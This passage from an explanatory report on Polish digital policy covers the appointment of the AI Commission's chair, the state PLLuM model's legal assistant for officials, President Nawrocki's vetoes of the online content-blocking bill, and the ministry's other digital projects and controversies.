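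Public questions about her independence centred on her work at Microsoft, where she helped clients adopt AI from 2019 to 2023. She said this experience was an advantage because a regulator should know how the market works, and she promised to resist political pressure and corporate lobbying. When Krzysztof Izdebski of the Batory Foundation asked about the openness of the AI Commission's meetings with interest groups, she supported a public calendar of such meetings for the chair, the deputies and the other members.

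Krzypkowska's ties to the ministry deserve at least as much attention. The ministry provides the AI Commission's offices and administrative staff, and ministry employees can carry out many of the commission's tasks, though they cannot issue its decisions. If the chair dies or loses office, the digital minister chooses which deputy takes over. Krzypkowska might also have to inspect systems she helped to build, since she had been in charge of PLLuM, the state's AI model.

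The law also contains safeguards. Parliament can remove the chair only for specific reasons, such as a criminal conviction or a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules. The chair cannot belong to a political party or own shares in companies the AI Commission supervises, and ministry staff are legally independent when they work on the Commission's behalf. These rules protect a chair who wants to be independent, but they don't guarantee that the ministry will supply enough staff.

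The Sejm appointed her on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). Some members of the digital affairs committee had wanted the law to require a three-fifths majority, which might have forced the government to seek a candidate acceptable to the opposition. She received 62 per cent of the votes cast, so she would have narrowly met that requirement. The Senate still had to consent, but by the end of the month she was giving interviews as chair.

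Her plans are close to Standerski's. Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) reported that at the hearing she made sandboxes a priority and presented the AI Commission as more than an office for punishing firms. But she also said her first inspections would target systems that assess employees' emotions at work, and the tools for making sexual images that the omnibus banned from 2 December 2026.

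In Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), the head of the AI commission dismissed talk of AI agents taking control as anthropomorphism. She said people design and train these systems and should answer for them. She wanted to focus on present risks, such as AI deciding who gets a job. Complaints were already arriving a month before the formal procedure opened.

### PLLuM and the AI factories

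PLLuM is a Polish-language AI model that the ministry is adapting for public administration. It already answers questions in mObywatel, and several cities use it. On 24 August 2026, Standerski and Szymon Łukasik of NASK presented its next use, an assistant for officials. The prime minister's office, the state's legal counsel and the ministries were to be among the first to receive it, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Prawny asystent AI dla polskich urzędników. „Musi być już precyzyjny”* (2026).

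The basic version answers questions, while the advanced version works as a legal assistant that finds the relevant provisions and writes notes with sources. Standerski gave the example of an official who asks whether a Polish office can register a same-sex marriage performed abroad. The assistant would cite a regulation that had taken effect the day before and rulings by Poland's Supreme Administrative Court and the EU's Court of Justice.

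He said the legal assistant had to be precise, and it was proving the hardest part to test. Testers enter a legal problem, the assistant produces two or three answers, and they choose the one closest to the actual law. This helps improve the model but does not measure how often the assistant is right, because even the closest answer can be wrong. A second function, which removes personal data from documents, had the obvious fault of deleting every date, including the document's own.

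Standerski's main safeguard is that the assistant makes no decisions. The official who signs a document is responsible for it, and signing means that he or she has read and analysed the text. But a busy official may still sign without checking. The risk will grow with a generator for routine letters, due by the end of the year. Standerski said the ministry was working on guidelines for checking its output.

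He was more cautious about the courts. He wanted them to use AI for time-consuming tasks, such as preparing minutes and removing personal data from judgments so they could be published faster, but not for deciding cases. He thought even these uses would take time to introduce because the courts had not yet fully digitised their work.

The ministry is also involved in two AI factories, PIAST in Poznań and GAIA AI in Kraków, which are EU-backed centres that give companies and researchers access to supercomputers and expert help. Standerski announced a timetable for them at Karpacz in September. In 2017 he criticised the Morawiecki plan for giving the state too many roles at once. His own ministry now comes close to having too many roles in AI, since it wrote the law, supplies the regulator's staff, develops a model and supports the centres where others can build theirs.

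## What has he done with the rest of the digital portfolio?

President Nawrocki signed the Polish AI law, but in 2026 he twice vetoed the ministry's other major bill, which would have let officials order illegal online content to be blocked. The Polish press calls it the internet bill. Standerski has promised a third version.

### What the internet bill would have done

The ministry wrote the bill to apply the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation on how online platforms deal with illegal content. Platforms have to let users report such content, give reasons when they remove a post, and consider the author's appeal. These duties bind platforms directly, but each country has to appoint a digital services coordinator to enforce them.

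EU countries had until February 2024 to designate national authorities under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Poland opened a consultation on its bill on 5 January 2024, three weeks after Standerski took office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill implementing the Digital Services Act and designating national competent authorities*. The bill did not enter parliament until 29 September 2025. By then the European Commission had taken Poland and four other countries to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to apply the DSA effectively.

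Besides naming a coordinator, the bill gave the telecommunications regulator, UKE, and the National Broadcasting Council, KRRiT, the power to block online content. The content they could block included criminal threats, child abuse, incitement to suicide, hate speech and breaches of intellectual property rights, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes Orwellian law allowing blocking of online content* (2026).

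A user who came across a criminal threat, for example, could ask the regulator to block it, as could the police, prosecutors or the tax administration. The regulator would notify the author, who would have 14 days to object. If the author objected, a court would review the decision. Otherwise, the block would take effect after the deadline. The bill also gave users clearer ways to challenge a platform that had removed their posts, and to have the posts restored if the platform had no good reason for removing them.

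An earlier draft would have allowed blocking without giving the author a chance to respond. Human rights groups and the right-wing opposition objected, and the final version dropped that provision.

### The president's decisions

Nawrocki, who is aligned with the right-wing opposition, vetoed the bill on 9 January 2026. He accepted that the internet was dangerous, especially for children, and needed regulation. But he objected to officials deciding what people may post, which he compared to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *1984*. A court would review a case only if the post's author objected within 14 days, and he thought this would leave ordinary people fighting the bureaucracy for their right to speak. Rzeczpospolita's *Nawrocki zawetował ustawę, ale rząd znalazł nietypowy sposób. To może się udać* (2026) adds that he blamed late additions for ruining an important law.

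Gawkowski replied that the veto protected "paedophiles and scammers". Days before the veto, the Panoptykon Foundation, which campaigns against technological threats to civil liberties, had published an appeal in which 132 experts asked the president's wife to support the law. That counts against the charge of censorship, at least for this version of the law. But Nawrocki had a point about the deadline, since an author who missed it would lose the automatic route to a judge.

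The coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override a veto in the Sejm, so the government split the bill in two. One half made the head of UKE the digital services coordinator, and Nawrocki signed it on 25 September. His spokesman, Rafał Leśkiewicz, called this a triumph of the presidential veto and said the law was now better, as Winogrodzki (2026) reported in *Nawrocki podpisał pięć ustaw, jego rzecznik zwrócił uwagę na jedną*. The law took effect on 6 November.

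Interia Biznes' *Prezydent podpisał ustawę pozwalającą na wdrożenie DSA* reported that Poland would be able to punish online platforms. In practice, this mostly means platforms established in Poland. The European Commission supervises the largest ones, such as Facebook and TikTok, together with the country where each has its European base.

The other half contained the blocking powers. Tusk sent it to the Sejm on 9 June with a letter stating that it carried out EU law (the Sejm's *Druk nr 2693*, 2026). Parliament finished work on it on 22 October. According to Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes law on removing harmful online content, warning of "censorship"* (2026), the heads of UKE and KRRiT could order the blocking of violent or threatening content aimed at people because of their race, nationality, ethnicity, religion or political affiliation. At the request of the police or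 a prosecutor, they could immediately block content that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or in which someone accepted a contract to kill.

Nawrocki vetoed this half on 13 November. In a recording quoted by wPolityce.pl's *Kluczowa decyzja prezydenta! Zawetował tę ustawę* (2026), he warned that the spectre of the "official-censor" had returned. He argued that only independent judges should decide whether a post amounts to a crime. He also thought his first veto had worked, because it led the government to separate the EU rules from the blocking powers. But according to InternetUA's *Президент Польщі ветував законопроєкт про цифрові послуги* (2026), officials' powers then grew again in the final stage of legislation, and he called the result preventive censorship.

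The president denied that his veto left people unprotected, saying the state could already act against online threats. He also said he would not give in to blackmail by the government, especially when it held security and freedom hostage (Nasz Dziennik's *Prezydent podpisał sześć ustaw, jedną zawetował*, 2026). One of his advisers, Szymon Stachowiak, warned in Polskie Radio's *Doradca prezydenta atakuje rząd* that politicians could misuse the law.

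The ministry saw the bill as a way to act quickly while respecting users' rights. Gawkowski told Senate committees in October that it protected users and did not limit free speech in any way, according to Radio ZET's *„Próba cenzurowania internetu"?* (2026). After the veto, he held the president personally responsible for the hatred and deaths caused by the internet. On the day of the veto, Standerski called it a black day for internet users and said the president had sided with those who make money from illegal content, according to Polskie Radio's *Nawrocki zawetował ustawę. Standerski: czarny dzień dla użytkowników internetu*.

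The main disagreement is about whether an official may order a block before a court has ruled. The DSA regulates what happens when a court or an administrative authority orders a platform to act against illegal content, but national law determines who can issue such orders. The government could probably meet the president's main objection by sending every request to a judge first. That would delay blocking, which matters most for content that encourages suicide.

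### Standerski's plan for a third version

On 18 November Standerski told Radio ZET (2026) that the ministry would hold consultations, write to the president to ask what he had really objected to this time, and then submit a new bill around the turn of the year.

The question is partly rhetorical, since Nawrocki had given his reasons five days earlier. But a written answer could still be useful if he said whether he would accept any blocking by officials, for example in emergencies, with a judge reviewing the order afterwards. Consultations might also show which safeguards would keep the support of groups such as Panoptykon.

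The timetable is tight but possible. The second bill took just over five months to get from the government to the president's veto. At the same pace, a bill submitted in January would reach the president by the summer of 2027, a few months before the parliamentary term ends.

### Fraudulent advertising

Standerski's promise on fraudulent online advertising has the same deadline. Rafał Brzoska, head of the parcel-locker company InPost, has campaigned on the subject since scammers used his image in fake Facebook advertisements. In November 2026 he pressed Standerski for action and, when Standerski made the promise, said he would hold him to it, according to Interia Biznes.

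The vetoed bill would have helped with part of the problem. Warsaw Business Journal's *President vetoes law blocking illegal content on the internet* (2026) lists fraud and identity theft among the crimes the bill covered, so the authorities could have ordered platforms to block a fraudulent advertisement once someone had found it. A stricter law could make platforms check advertisers' identities before accepting their money. It is unclear which approach Standerski has in mind, or whether he would put the rules in the new internet bill. Either way, the rules would need the president's signature.

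For now, the government mostly relies on Brussels. In late August 2026, it asked the European Commission to fine Meta, Facebook's owner, €250 million for failing to deal properly with fraudulent advertisements, InternetUA reported. In December 2025, it had asked the EU to act against TikTok over videos of AI-generated young women calling for Poland to leave the EU. Standerski signed that request. The government's spokesman said the videos were undoubtedly Russian disinformation.

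### The State Digitalisation Strategy

The cabinet adopted the State Digitalisation Strategy in June 2026. It sets the direction of Polish digital policy until 2035, and its main target is to make key public services fully digital by 2030, according to Interia Biznes' *Przyjęto nową strategię cyfryzacji państwa. "Mówimy o dekadzie zmian"*. The government's digital skills target is also set for 2030. Both targets come from the EU, which set them for the Union as a whole in 2022.

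Standerski coordinates the strategy, but most of the work falls to other ministries, which run their own services and registers. He can influence them mainly through the Committee on Digitalisation.

In 2017 Standerski criticised the Morawiecki plan for looking only 13 years ahead, to 2030, and for announcing follow-up programmes without dates. His own digital strategy looks only nine years ahead. That is easier to defend in a field that changes so quickly, but his criticism about missing dates applies equally to the strategy. Little more than four years remain to meet the 2030 target, so each ministry needs to know which services it has to finish and when.

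### mObywatel and the business wallet

mObywatel is the part of Standerski's portfolio that most Poles are likely to use themselves. Millions of people have the app, which holds digital versions of official documents and gives access to public services. The previous government launched the current version in July 2023, and gave its digital identity card nearly the same legal standing as the plastic one. Standerski therefore took over a working product.

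His CYBERSEC biography lists him as responsible for developing the app. The agency that builds it answered to Gawkowski under the 2024 division of work, so Standerski probably decides what the app should do more than he manages the programmers.

The main additions since then include the PLLuM assistant. The ministry also planned to let people register a business in the app from November 2026. Sole traders could already register online through a government website, so this is a smaller change than naTemat suggested when it wrote that the feature would do away with the visit to a government office.

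Standerski has much greater hopes for the digital wallet for businesses, which he announced at Karpacz in September while talking with Michał Kanownik, the head of a digital industry association. He said traditional bureaucracy would "simply disappear" once companies could use the wallet for their reporting.

That is too optimistic, because a wallet cannot supply facts that no public register contains. It can save a firm from sending the state information that the state already holds, such as its address or registration number, but a company that has to document how it tested an AI system would still have to do the tests and write up the results. The wallet also depends partly on the EU, because a Polish version would have to work with the common European business wallet that the European Commission proposed in November 2025.

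### The MyDr leak

In August 2026 patient data leaked from MyDr, a system that medical practices use to manage appointments and records. That month, Money.pl reported on Gramatyka's comments, apparently about the same leak, and referred to the data of millions of Poles. It is unclear exactly which records leaked. This matters to patients because they can't change their medical history the way they can replace an identity card.

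On 25 August, Standerski announced that people would soon be able to check on the government website bezpiecznedane.gov.pl whether the leak had affected them. Interia Biznes' *Wielki wyciek danych. Sprawdź, czy twoich też. "Kwestia kilkudziesięciu godzin"* quoted the waiting time as "several dozen hours", which on the most generous reading meant by 29 August. The promise was realistic because the site had existed since 2023 and the government mainly had to add the new data. It is unclear whether the government met the deadline.

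Cybersecurity was Olszewski's field, but Standerski may have had his own reason to be involved because he reportedly chaired the digital health care group.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Critics also argue that the Polish state relies too heavily on foreign technology companies. *Cyfrowa racja stanu* ("The digital national interest"), a July 2026 report by the economists' network Polska Sieć Ekonomii, made this case at length. Związek Polska Chmura, an association of Polish cloud companies, commissioned the report. Its members would benefit if public offices bought less from their foreign competitors.

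*Wielka chmura, mały rozum. Jak polskie państwo robi autosabotaż* (2026), a sympathetic Spider's Web article about the report, gives its main figures. Poland's trade deficit in digital products passed 60 billion złotys in 2025. By 2030, its technology imports are expected to cost more than all its imports of energy raw materials. Public administration spent at least 7 billion złotys on IT systems in 2024.

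The deficit covers the whole economy, including what private firms and households buy, so it doesn't measure the state's purchases alone. Even if all of the 7 billion złoty had gone abroad, it would have equalled only about an eighth of the deficit. The stronger argument for buying Polish is that a foreign supplier could cut off a system the state depends on, or its own government could press it to do so.

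The article's complaint about oversight is closer to Standerski's work. The article argues that the state does not know where its IT money ends up and does not centrally audit what it buys. The Committee on Digitalisation reviews projects, which is different from tracking who eventually gets paid. But it could ask each ministry to state how far a project would tie the ministry to one supplier and what switching would cost.

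Standerski does not appear to have answered the report directly. PLLuM and the two AI factories partly address it by giving public offices and Polish companies an alternative to buying everything from abroad. According to naTemat's account of his appearance at Karpacz, the government also plans to double the country's data-centre market. This would bring more computing power to Poland, but foreign companies can own data centres there too.
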